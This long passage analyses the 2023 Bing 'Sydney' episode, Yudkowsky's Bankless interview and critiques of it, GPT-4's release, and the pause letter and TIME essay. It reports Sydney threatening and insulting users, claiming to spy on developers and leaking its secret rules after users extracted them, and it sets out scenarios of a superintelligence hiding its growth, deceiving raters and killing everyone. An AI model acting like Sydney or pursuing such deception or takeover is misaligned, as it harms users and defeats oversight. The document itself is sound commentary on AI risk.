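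Other people thought the model was playing a part it had learned from its training text. Willison wrote that it had absorbed too much bad science fiction, and *Bing Unbound*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared its talk to that of a Hollywood rogue AI. Ben Thompson quotes a Twitter user called janus, who suggested that language models settle into characters that are common in human stories. Thompson thought this one had become someone clever and underappreciated who constantly feels disrespected. Nobody has confirmed this, and doing so would probably be difficult.

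Sydney could also read about itself through its web search. The search brought von Hagen's tweet into one conversation, and in others Sydney attacked news articles about its mistakes. Some observers speculated that reports of a deranged chatbot were teaching it to act deranged. Such reports could make an individual conversation worse, because search results become part of the text that the model continues. But they can't have been the original cause of the behaviour, because the user in India encountered it before there was any press coverage.

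### A million visitors and a few hundred points

Willison's post of 15 February had drawn more than a million unique visitors by the 24th. Many came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and from a tweet by Elon Musk. The post also led to Willison's first appearance on live television. TIME ran an article centred on von Hagen. The New York Times, the Associated Press and Bloomberg took the story to people who would never have joined the waiting list.

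Posts that drew conclusions about AI safety had a smaller and more familiar audience. Among the posts that LessWrong lists as linking to *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Mowshowitz's roundup of 21 February had 170 points and *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, from 17 February, had 113. Points count votes rather than readers, so they aren't directly comparable with Willison's million. But Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* had scored 889 the year before, so Sydney doesn't seem to have brought an unusually large audience to the forum in its first week.

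Willison told the million visitors to his blog that the new Bing might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" applications of AI so far. He said he had been laughing at the examples all day, and he picked out lines for T-shirts. He reminded readers that a model which writes about its despair at losing its memory is predicting text, not having a crisis. His more serious complaint was about accuracy rather than extinction. Microsoft's launch demonstration had compared the finances of Gap and Lululemon using many made-up figures, and he thought a search engine that invents numbers was close to the worst use of the technology.

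The Sydney episode spread an image of a chatbot, released by one of the world's largest companies, telling a named person that its rules mattered more than his safety. Yudkowsky's argument had lacked such an image. Before February 2023, its illustrations were invented (a microscopic factory) or taken from biology (natural selection and contraception), and a newcomer could dismiss both as speculation.

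### People who took it as a warning

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote the LessWrong post that Gwern commented on. He collected at least ten of the conversations, including one where the chatbot told a user it didn't care whether he was dead or alive. In the title, he called Bing Chat "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the examples were probably not misalignment at all. Language models make up facts about the world and can just as easily make up facts about their own intentions, so a chatbot's statement that it wants revenge is poor evidence that anything in the system is seeking it.

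Mowshowitz largely accepted this. He warned readers not to take a text predictor's output seriously when someone has asked it how it feels. He was alarmed instead that the companies had released the system well before it was ready, which he saw as a rehearsal for a race with much higher stakes. But he also thought Sydney might be about the best warning anyone could hope for, because it frightened ordinary people and was mostly harmless. *AI #1* became the first of a weekly series. One reader later commented that the Bing episode had prompted them to look more deeply into AI safety, though they would probably have done so eventually.

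The clearest case outside that circle is *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, by the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel. On the day Roose's transcript appeared, Hoel had published "I am Bing, and I am evil", which argued that it was time to panic about AI safety. He had known that such models could behave like this, but had not expected Microsoft to release one so unhinged and so convincing. A week later he answered the objections he had met, drawing much of his material from Yudkowsky. To the objection that chatbots are only autocomplete, he replied that evolution "merely" optimized humans to spread their genes, an analogy he credited to Yudkowsky. He also quoted the DeepMind alignment team's August 2022 summary of the claims in *AGI Ruin*.

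So Sydney led Hoel to present a good part of the doom argument to his readers, though he kept some distance from Yudkowsky. He called Yudkowsky "somewhat controversial" and traced the idea that a superintelligence might destroy humanity in pursuit of some unrelated goal to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. He told readers they need not believe any particular doomsday scenario. He was also more hopeful about stopping the technology than Yudkowsky had been in 2022, because only a handful of big companies could build systems like Bing and the public could pressure them.

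Dorf, a law professor, reached the conclusion "Be very afraid" without citing Yudkowsky. He accepted that Sydney was not sentient but argued that this was no comfort, because a virus isn't sentient either, and may not even be alive, yet does terrible damage. A model trained on human writing also absorbs people's worst impulses, and he doubted that an external filter would work forever.

Yudkowsky was commenting on Twitter that week. He was interested in whether users could get Bing to write something racist, because the developers were trying hard to prevent it. He saw the attempts, which succeeded, as a test of whether developers could make a system do what they wanted. He also argued with the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who thought that several AGIs would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky answered that aligning even one is extremely difficult and that building more does not make it easier.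 His Bankless interview came out a few days after Roose's transcript, so it is unclear whether the hosts had heard of Sydney when they recorded it.

### What a threat from Sydney is evidence of

The episode is good evidence that a large company will release a system it can't control. Microsoft told the model to be positive and to keep its code name and rules secret, but users had both the name and the rules within two days, and the model compared a reporter to Hitler. A complaint about the same behaviour had appeared on the company's own forum eleven weeks before the launch. The episode gave people reason to doubt that big firms would test such systems thoroughly, even if only to avoid embarrassment.

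Sydney's behavior is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. If Microsoft left out a stage of training that had kept ChatGPT mostly polite, then Sydney shows what happens when a company in a hurry doesn't use the methods it has. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. Yudkowsky would not count a chatbot as aligned just because it was polite, and by the same reasoning Sydney's rudeness can't show much about alignment.

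The doom argument also needs a system that competently pursues a goal against people's wishes, and Sydney did not do that. It threatened to report von Hagen and to block Ben Thompson, but the leaked instructions limited its actions to the chat box. It claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. When Roose asked for the names of low-level employees on the project, it gave generic placeholder names: Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. It was not carrying out a plan against its users, because it kept no memory from one conversation to the next, and its hostility to von Hagen was gone when Thompson asked about him.

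Sydney was close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared. *AGI Ruin* describes a dangerous system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, whereas Sydney was openly hostile when it could do almost nothing. The episode arguably even supports Christiano's side of their dispute, since a weak system failed in public, nobody died, and engineers learned something, though how much is unclear. Microsoft's quickest remedy was to end conversations after five messages, which kept users away from the behaviour but didn't show that anyone understood it.

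Dorf's point about the virus still holds. A model that is only predicting what a villain would say could still do harm if a company let it send emails or run code. That is a good reason to worry about giving erratic systems more power. But killing everyone would take a degree of competence that nothing in the transcripts suggests.

### The danger of believing it

Olson thought people who feared Sydney's intentions should worry instead that it could emotionally manipulate its users. She wrote that the chatbot was not sentient and that its behaviour was no great surprise to anyone who had studied language models. She quoted Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, who said people could now see how such a system might persuasively tell someone to leave their husband, drink bleach or take their own life. Mitchell was thinking of children and of people who are less stable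 or easily persuaded. Olson added that many users of Replika, an AI companion app, already believed their companions were conscious and deserved rights.

The reactions to Sydney gave some evidence for this. Ben Thompson, who has written about technology for years, did not think Sydney was sentient. Even so, he called talking to it the most surprising computer experience of his life, referred to the chatbot as "she", felt a bit of sympathy for Blake Lemoine, and wanted a company to sell him Sydney without the restrictions. If two hours with Sydney could affect a professional sceptic this way, Mitchell's worry about lonelier and younger users seems well founded. But Microsoft reported that 71% of early users had responded positively, and most people never saw the chatbot's strange side.

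Olson's remedy was also much more modest than anything Yudkowsky would accept. She wanted Microsoft to scale back its ambitions, perhaps to a simple tool that summarizes search results. A reader could follow her reasoning and be thoroughly alarmed by Sydney without gaining any new reason to expect human extinction.

Her concern overlaps with Yudkowsky's on one point. A couple of weeks after the height of the episode, he asked Microsoft to stop Sydney from claiming to be conscious. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #3*, the company addressed the request within hours.

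## The Bankless interview: the argument told to cryptocurrency investors

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, a show that teaches listeners how to use cryptocurrency to manage money without banks. On 20 February 2023, with Sydney still in the news, they released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview in which Yudkowsky told listeners that AI was going to kill them. It runs for 1 hour and 38 minutes and was the show's first episode on AI.

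ChatGPT gave the hosts their subject, but they had other reasons to think of Yudkowsky as a guest. In the *Full Transcript*, Adams calls LessWrong a fantastic blog and mentions hearing Yudkowsky's 2018 interview with Sam Harris. Most listeners were new to the argument, but some people who had made money from cryptocurrency had already donated to MIRI, among them Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Yudkowsky thanked these donors at the end of the episode and said they had really made a difference.

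The hosts probably recorded the interview in the week or so after 6 February. Adams asks about Bard, which Google unveiled that day, so the recording can't be much earlier. Nobody mentions Bing, although Yudkowsky talks about Microsoft's research laboratories. Three people discussing dangerous AI for an hour and a half would very likely have brought up Sydney if they had recorded after 16 February, when Kevin Roose's transcript appeared. If this dating is right, Sydney had nothing to do with the invitation, though it may have helped the episode find listeners.

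### An agenda that collapsed

The hosts, who write an agenda for every episode, planned to start this one with ChatGPT, move on to superintelligence and its dangers, and end with cryptocurrency, the metaverse and AI. One planned question was whether programmable money might give AIs something to use against people. They never reached the last part. Hoffman said there was no point in continuing with the agenda once Yudkowsky had explained that everyone would die.

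Adams recorded a warning for the start of the episode, telling people not to listen if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. He was shaken himself. He wanted to refute some of what he had heard but admitted he didn't know enough to disagree, and he regretted having been "caught flat-footed". The hosts raised many of the obvious objections, some of which Adams introduced as questions from the ten-year-old in him. But Yudkowsky had twenty years' practice in making his case, and they rarely pressed him on his answers.

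### Markets and chess engines

To explain what a superintelligence would be like, Yudkowsky started from an idea his audience knew, the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. He used a weaker version, in which prices can be wrong but an ordinary person can't tell when. He said that even an arrogant investor, if at all realistic, thinks he knows better than the market about roughly one price in a million. Someone who knew better about one price in ten could double his money every day by trading on those alone, and nobody can do that.

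Yudkowsky uses chess programs to extend the idea from predictions to actions. Stockfish, one of the strongest, may not find the best possible move, but a person who overrides its choice will do worse. A superintelligence, as Yudkowsky describes it, would have this advantage over all of humanity in everything. It would already have taken account of whatever people know, and anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

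The comparison with markets suited investors, many of whom must have lost money betting that a price was wrong. That gave them some experience of dealing with something that draws on more knowledge than they have. But the comparison doesn't show that anybody can build a mind with that advantage. Markets are hard to beat because many well-informed people trade in them, and Stockfish is hard to beat because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. In politics and biology, much of the relevant information is missing or hard to get. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Stockfish works in a very narrow domain, and that some of his friends had beaten the market during the COVID-19 pandemic.

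When Hoffman suggested that nobody could know what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, Yudkowsky returned to chess. He said he could predict that Stockfish would win but not which moves it would make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play at least as well. In the same way, he could predict, without knowing how it would happen, that everybody would be dead, because a superintelligence could always put living people's atoms to some use it valued more.

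The chess comparison is weaker here. We know Stockfish will win because its programmers gave it that goal, but when Adams asked what an AI would aim for, Yudkowsky answered "darned if I know". His prediction depends on the claim that almost any goal would give an AI reason to use up people and their farms, and chess provides no evidence for that claim.

Adams and some of his listeners noticed the gap. In a follow-up session, one of them asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky granted that it would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he thought that getting it to care a tiny bit was as hard as getting it to care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer runs it only a small fraction of the time. Adams pointed out that people let many animals live. Yudkowsky replied that we keep cows because we can't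 yet design anything better at turning grass into meat, whereas a superintelligence could improve on what evolution made. He added that some people do care about cows, for reasons that go back to the details of human evolution, and that such concern wouldn't arise in an AI on its own.

Another listener thought it might come from the training data, which people wrote and which contains their values. Yudkowsky called this a "distant glimmer of hope". He said an AI trained on human writing would probably understand something about human values, but that nobody knows how to find that understanding inside the system and make it control what the system does.

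### Everyone dead in the same second

When Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence, Yudkowsky said that you mostly wouldn't, "because you are dead". Adams laughed. Yudkowsky then retold the story from *AGI Ruin* about proteins ordered by email, adding a beginning and a more exact ending. In this version, a laboratory gets a huge investment or makes a technical advance, and its AI crosses some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. Its abilities grow faster and faster, and it tells nobody. A couple of days after its microscopic machines start copying themselves, everybody on Earth falls over dead in the same second.

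The story contradicts the picture most people get from films, in which humans fight robots or serve them. When Hoffman spoke of AIs enslaving us, Yudkowsky interrupted to say that they wouldn't. The story also leaves no time for a warning. Yudkowsky later predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. He doubted that a smaller disaster would help, because COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans and, as far as he could tell, the authorities had learned very little from it.

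He cited Go as evidence that AI could advance suddenly. Go programs went from matching professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year, and soon afterwards they were teaching themselves from scratch. He added that none of these systems got smarter while running, as people do over their lives.

The biology is still the weak point. In the follow-up session, a listener objected that the AI in the story needs human hands, and Hoffman said the story seemed to depend on technology nobody has. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the AI being able to invent that technology, as humans invented technology that chimpanzees couldn't, and he recommended *Nanosystems*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler. A commenter on the transcript answered that no amount of intelligence can replace experiments nobody has done. On this view, an AI would need big factories and a lot of money, and people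 would probably notice. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't settle the matter, since humans developed their technology over thousands of years, largely by trial and error.

### Strawberries and ice cream

Adams asked why it should be so hard to teach an AI basic morality. Yudkowsky said he'd be worried even about a much simpler task, which was to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Nobody can make such a copy today, so the AI would have to be powerful enough to invent new technology, but the goal involves no moral subtleties. The example corrects a common misunderstanding that alignment is mainly a dispute over whose values to use.

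Yudkowsky gave the hosts two examples as evidence that training doesn't instil the intended goal. The first was his usual one, natural selection and contraception, and the second was ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to want honey, fruit and fatty meat because those foods kept them alive. Ice cream has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything they came across, and we like it better. By analogy, he suggested that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might come to prefer tiny human-like things that are easier to predict, though he called this a very unreliable wild guess.

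The ice cream example is easier to remember than a thesis about goals, and it shows that a simple selection process can have odd results. Whether the same thing would happen with AI depends on how closely training resembles evolution, and the hosts were not equipped to ask about that.

### A billion tons of laundry detergent

Adams also asked why AI developers couldn't agree to be very careful, given that the world had lived with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Yudkowsky said that AI was much harder to control. Early in the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, did the calculations and found that it wouldn't. In his thought experiment, people can instead build the bomb out of a billion tons of laundry detergent. Smaller piles spit out gold. Above a certain size, a pile ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone, but nobody can calculate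 that size, and the chief executives collecting the gold make fun of the idea that a pile could ignite the atmosphere.

To be safe, governments would have to control detergent in every country, including North Korea. Yudkowsky couldn't see how the world would ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both attack Russia with nuclear weapons for building too large a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In the follow-up session he added that, unlike with AI, everyone understood what a nuclear war would do and nobody stood to make money by starting a small one.

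The detergent story makes it easy to see that people can profit right up to the moment of disaster without seeing it coming. But it makes AI seem harder to monitor than it would be, because anyone can buy detergent. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, so governments would have far fewer places to watch. The story also assumes that the pile explodes once it reaches a certain size, and Yudkowsky's critics dispute that AI has such a threshold.

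### "As an experiment"

Yudkowsky was on sabbatical because he felt burned out and, after twenty years of work on the problem, had concluded that everyone was going to die. His health wasn't good. He thought he might later join a small organization such as Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, or keep writing about why the problem is hard. He wasn't sure what he would do if someone gave MIRI another $50 million. With a billion, he might pay AI researchers to live on an island, so that they would at least stop building AI.

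Yudkowsky told the hosts about a 2015 conference on the risk of AI disaster. Elon Musk attended, and Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people were finally going to act. The conference led instead to OpenAI and its original plan to share its technology openly, which he considered close to the worst possible response. He said that he did his crying then, and afterwards kept fighting until he ran out of things he could do.

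He had no concrete hopes for the interview either. He went on the show "as an experiment", to say what he thought and see what happened. He expected it to do more harm than good, mostly because some listeners would rush to pursue what they thought was a brilliant idea for solving alignment. He saw a small chance that one of them would think of something he had missed. His only advice to the rest was not to make things worse, and he apologized for not having a better answer.

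He was just as gloomy about politics. He said that politicians didn't understand the problem, that the heads of the major laboratories seemed openly contemptuous of it, and that he wasn't sure what people would do even if more of them became aware of the danger. Technical problems at least have solutions in principle, he argued, and "anybody who's hoping for a political solution has frankly not understood the technical problem". When Hoffman asked what he would do with godlike power over AI research for the 2020s, he first thought of shutting down all the large GPU clusters. So he already thought a halt was needed, but he saw no way to get one. He called for one anyway in TIME the next month.

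Adams thought Yudkowsky had never sounded so dire. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the change since 2018. He had run out of sources of hope, and AI had become such a "visible disaster" that he could now say what he had been thinking for a while without people simply failing to understand.

This is the best direct evidence that progress in AI affected what Yudkowsky was willing to tell the public. It is his own account, though, and he doesn't single out ChatGPT. He had already been as blunt with LessWrong's readers in "Death With Dignity", so visible progress may explain only why he was now as blunt with a wider audience.

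### The follow-up session and the audience

After the recording, Yudkowsky offered to come back and answer listeners' questions. He did so in a live audio session on Twitter, sometime between 20 February and 28 February, when a transcript appeared on LessWrong. By then Sydney had given him a new illustration, but his argument hadn't changed. He joked that an AI would find plenty of humans to help it, since "Bing already has its partisans". He also mentioned researchers' attempts to stop language models from threatening to kill their users. He said this was a different problem from alignment, but then allowed that the two were similar at their core, because both are about getting a system to do what you want and nothing else.

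Adams asked what OpenAI ought to do. Yudkowsky said that he would rename it ClosedAI, get out of the deal with Microsoft if possible, stop generating hype, earn money quietly from business customers and try to build systems that are easier to align. He said the company would then fail and the world would end, but with more dignity.

The size of the interview's audience is uncertain. The only count is from YouTube, where a copy of the episode's page from Bankless (2023), stored no later than 6 September 2025, shows 294,537 views. Fewer people must have watched in February 2023, and an unknown number listened through podcast apps. Even the later YouTube figure is well below the million visitors who read Simon Willison's post about Bing in nine days, though those readers came to laugh at a chatbot, while the Bankless audience had chosen a long interview called "We're All Gonna Die".

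Bankless considered the episode a success. It normally keeps the hosts' private discussion of each episode for paying subscribers, but it released the half-hour Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023) to everyone the next day. It also sold the episode as a digital collectible. The listing, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*, promised MIRI 10% of the proceeds and offered artwork generated from the twenty seconds in which Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all. Within about a week, LessWrong also had a full transcript, because the podcast had "gotten a lot of traction", so some of the interview's audience already followed Yudkowsky.

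### Quintin Pope's objections

The most detailed reply came in March from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) cited the economist Robin Hanson's remark that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, and that sceptics seldom learn it and then attack the conclusion without addressing the arguments. Pope instead responded to the episode claim by claim.

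He mainly objects to the analogy with evolution. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up the brain and roughly determine what it finds rewarding, but people acquire most of their knowledge and values during their lives. In AI, the code that sets up the training corresponds to the genes, and the internal numbers that gradient descent adjusts correspond to what a person learns. So gradient descent directly changes what evolution could influence only indirectly.

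Pope treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs. Modern humans get a reward from eating ice cream and learn to want more of it, as anyone would expect. He therefore doesn't see ice cream as an example of a mind that was trained on foods such as gazelle and then misbehaved when desserts became available. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, partly because developers often don't know exactly which behaviour their reward models score highly.

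I think this seriously weakens the analogy, which was Yudkowsky's main evidence. It does less to show that present methods work, because developers can refuse to reward bad actions only if they recognize them, and Yudkowsky also argues that a capable system could deceive the people who rate it.

Pope also rejects the strawberry test, arguing that no upbringing could produce a human who cares only about copying one strawberry. The test therefore requires a kind of control that may not exist and nobody needs. In practice, developers can more easily instil behaviour for which they have many examples. They have many examples of people being decent or helpful, but none of people duplicating strawberries.

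He argues that Go is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. A computer can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one, but it can't run millions of scientific projects and score the results. Progress is often sudden on a single task but usually smoother across many.

Yudkowsky had told the hosts that researchers who knew his arguments and still disagreed lacked a "security mindset", the habit of looking for flaws as a determined attacker would. Pope answers that a computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon becomes useless because the attackers adapt. He argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would be close to a solution, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. He concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an attacker. Pope expects developers to shape a system's values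 before it can resist, but Yudkowsky doesn't trust them to know whether they have succeeded.

Pope found one remark baffling. Yudkowsky had said that he must be wrong about something, but that someone who is wrong about their first rocket shouldn't expect it to fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is the critic who says the rocket won't fly, not the person building it, so his mistakes ought to make everyone more hopeful. This seems right to me about Yudkowsky's specific arguments. His remark makes sense only if survival was extremely unlikely before anyone looked at the arguments, and he didn't explain to the Bankless audience why they should assume that.

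Yudkowsky replied briefly in the comments, calling the post "kinda long" and asking for its strongest point. Pope chose a passage about whether current AI improves itself. Yudkowsky said Pope had completely misunderstood him, since he had meant only that a finished model such as GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope added the correction to his post but argued that Yudkowsky's point still failed, because researchers had already built systems that learn while they run, and these didn't learn dramatically faster than other systems.

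Yudkowsky didn't answer the objections about evolution in that exchange. He said he was surprised that anyone would choose to argue with an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from *AGI Ruin*. Pope had done this seven months earlier, in a post on the evolution analogy that he said had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day. Some readers attributed the difference to people's love of a quarrel, which is probably part of it, but it also suggests that the podcast drew attention to objections as well as to the argument, even on LessWrong, where both were already available.

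### Hanson, Christiano and the question of tone

When the hosts asked who else they should talk to, Yudkowsky named several people, including two opponents, both of whom Bankless later interviewed. One was Hanson, who had argued with him at length around the end of the 2000s about whether a single AI could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky told the hosts that events had since gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, and that Hanson disagreed.

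Hanson's episode, Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), came out on 17 April as a "highly anticipated sequel". According to its list of topics, the conversation started with Yudkowsky's assumptions, then moved on to self-improving AIs, a world with many AIs, and whether to pause AI development. About twenty minutes near the end covered aliens.

The other opponent was Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky described him as the main technical voice on the other side and the one with a coherent view, but warned that he would find it harder to explain himself in concrete terms. According to a reader's comment on the *Full Transcript*, Christiano expected the world economy to double over about four years before it first doubled in a single year, and Yudkowsky thought this less likely. The reader added that the two expected much the same things over the next few years,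 so events would be slow to show which of them was right.

Listeners also argued about Yudkowsky's manner. One LessWrong reader who largely shared his fears complained that his "nerdy" tangents shut listeners out, and asked for something that people in the AI industry could digest. Another objected to his treatment of François Chollet, a well-known AI researcher at Google who had argued against an explosive growth of machine intelligence. On the show, Yudkowsky had dismissed Chollet's arguments and admitted that he couldn't pronounce Chollet's name. The reader called Yudkowsky's ideas about who counts as a serious critic "utterly ludicrous". Yudkowsky answered that he had refuted Chollet in an essay years before and that it would be dishonest to present him as the leading opposition.

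People outside LessWrong had a simpler complaint, which Adams passed on in the follow-up session. They called it doomerism, the latest in a long line of false alarms like the fear of nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting an event from past results alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

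(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If nuclear weapons are the only trial, and they haven't destroyed the world, this is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or one third. The figure falls as people add more failed prophecies. He thought the exercise was pointless, because nobody can find out how AI works by psychoanalysing the people who talk about it. He was right about that, but it didn't help his audience much, because most of them couldn't judge the technical claims and had little to go on beyond things like a speaker's record and manner.

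The hopelessness worried some people who took AI risk seriously. *AGI Ruin* and "Death With Dignity" had already provoked this reaction within effective altruism. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, written in response to "Death With Dignity", said the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon was wrong, and would be "very damaging" if the community widely adopted it. A general audience might give up or stop listening. At the end of the interview Adams, who always closes with action items, wasn't sure what to suggest and pointed people to MIRI's website.

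The hosts did neither. Adams compared himself to a patient receiving a terminal diagnosis, and half-jokingly asked Hoffman for counselling. Hoffman took it more calmly, and one listener suggested that this was because Hoffman, unlike Adams, had no children. The hosts then booked the follow-up session, looked for people who disagreed and promised more episodes about AI. Two podcasters who needed material are a poor sample, but the bleakness worked better with them than Yudkowsky had expected.

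## GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call in TIME to shut it all down

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT had introduced the public to a kind of model the industry already knew, but GPT-4 was more capable than anything OpenAI had released before. Fifteen days later, more than 1,100 people signed a letter calling on AI companies not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign it and wrote in TIME the same day that governments should stop such training everywhere and indefinitely, and should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

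### What GPT-4 could do in March 2023

OpenAI admitted in its release announcement, *GPT-4*, that in casual conversation the model sometimes seemed little different from GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT. On harder tasks, GPT-4 was more reliable and could follow much more detailed instructions.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams written for people. On a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates generally have to pass to practise, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. According to Mammoth Times' *OpenAI announces smarter AI model called GPT-4* (2023), the company also claimed that GPT-4 reached the 93rd percentile in reading and the 89th in mathematics on the SAT, a college admission test. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 other languages than GPT-3.5 did in English. GPT-4 could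 also interpret images, though OpenAI had not yet released this feature to the public.

OpenAI's figure for the bar exam, the top 10%, was too high. A later analysis, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that it is about right only in comparison with people who take the exam in February, most of whom are retaking it after failing in July. Among first-time takers, GPT-4 would have placed at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. That was still a very large improvement on GPT-3.5, which would have placed at about the 2nd percentile overall. The gains varied between exams. GPT-4 rose 40 percentile points on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, but none on the writing part of the GRE, a test for graduate schools.

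Nobody had this analysis in March 2023. The day after GPT-4's release, Illinois Tech's press statement *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) announced that an AI program could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. That goes too far, since lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. But anyone who read that a program had gone from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth between one version and the next had good reason to wonder how capable the following version would be.

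OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list, and Microsoft offered it through Bing. Most people could only read about it, so GPT-4 probably affected the public more through reports of its test scores than through use.

### A six-month pause on anything more powerful

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's existence, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't do so quickly.

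The institute's web page is dated 22 March, but the letter seems to have become public a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared it on an online forum early on 29 March, and Kahn (2023) reported it in Fortune that morning. By then it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It counts three DeepMind researchers too. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

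GPT-4 was a convenient limit for the pause letter to set. It was the strongest model the public knew about, so the limit would block the next step without taking anything away from existing users. The letter also used GPT-4 as evidence, citing OpenAI's technical report on the model and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now".

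But "more powerful than GPT-4" was a vague limit. The letter did not define power, and OpenAI had kept secret GPT-4's size and the amount of computing power used to train it. Neither a rival company nor an inspector could have known exactly when the company was about to exceed the limit.

The pause letter called for labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace us, and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilization, but it did not use the word "extinction".

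Some readers suspected that companies behind in the race wanted time to catch up. Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month, and Mostaque already ran one, so the suspicion had some basis, but it doesn't explain why Bengio or Russell signed. Mila, Bengio's institute, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

### Why Yudkowsky did not sign

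Yudkowsky's essay in TIME was titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He respected the letter's signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter warned about AI that could compete with people, while he worried about what would happen once AI was smarter than people. He wrote that the most likely result of building such a system under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

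Much of the essay would have been familiar to Bankless listeners, including the DNA sent by email and the chess program Stockfish. He added a picture of a hostile AI as an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than we do and starts out confined to computers. But he left out his examples of evolution and ice cream, along with nearly all his reasons for thinking that training won't produce the goals developers intend, so TIME's readers had to take that claim largely on trust. He wrote only that people could in principle make an AI care about them and that nobody yet knows how. One LessWrong reader remarked that Yudkowsky hadn't really made the argument for AI risk.

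Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do "our AI alignment homework", and that DeepMind had no plan at all. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement partly supports the first claim, since the company was using GPT-4 to help people evaluate AI output and called this the second phase of its alignment strategy. The claim about DeepMind is harsher than the record supports. The company had an alignment team that had published a point-by-point response to *AGI Ruin*, though Yudkowsky might answer that this did not amount to a plan.

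Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody can calculate in advance when AI will become dangerous, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with 10,000 times less computing power. But a developer worried about safety would need to know about a model's abilities, and OpenAI admitted that some of these were still hard to predict.

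Yudkowsky's argument that a six-month pause was too short rests on a rough comparison. More than 60 years passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years, which is sixty times the proposed pause. The length of one research programme doesn't tell us much about the length of another, and much of AI's progress had come in the previous decade. Still, few people who share his view of the problem would expect to solve it in six months.

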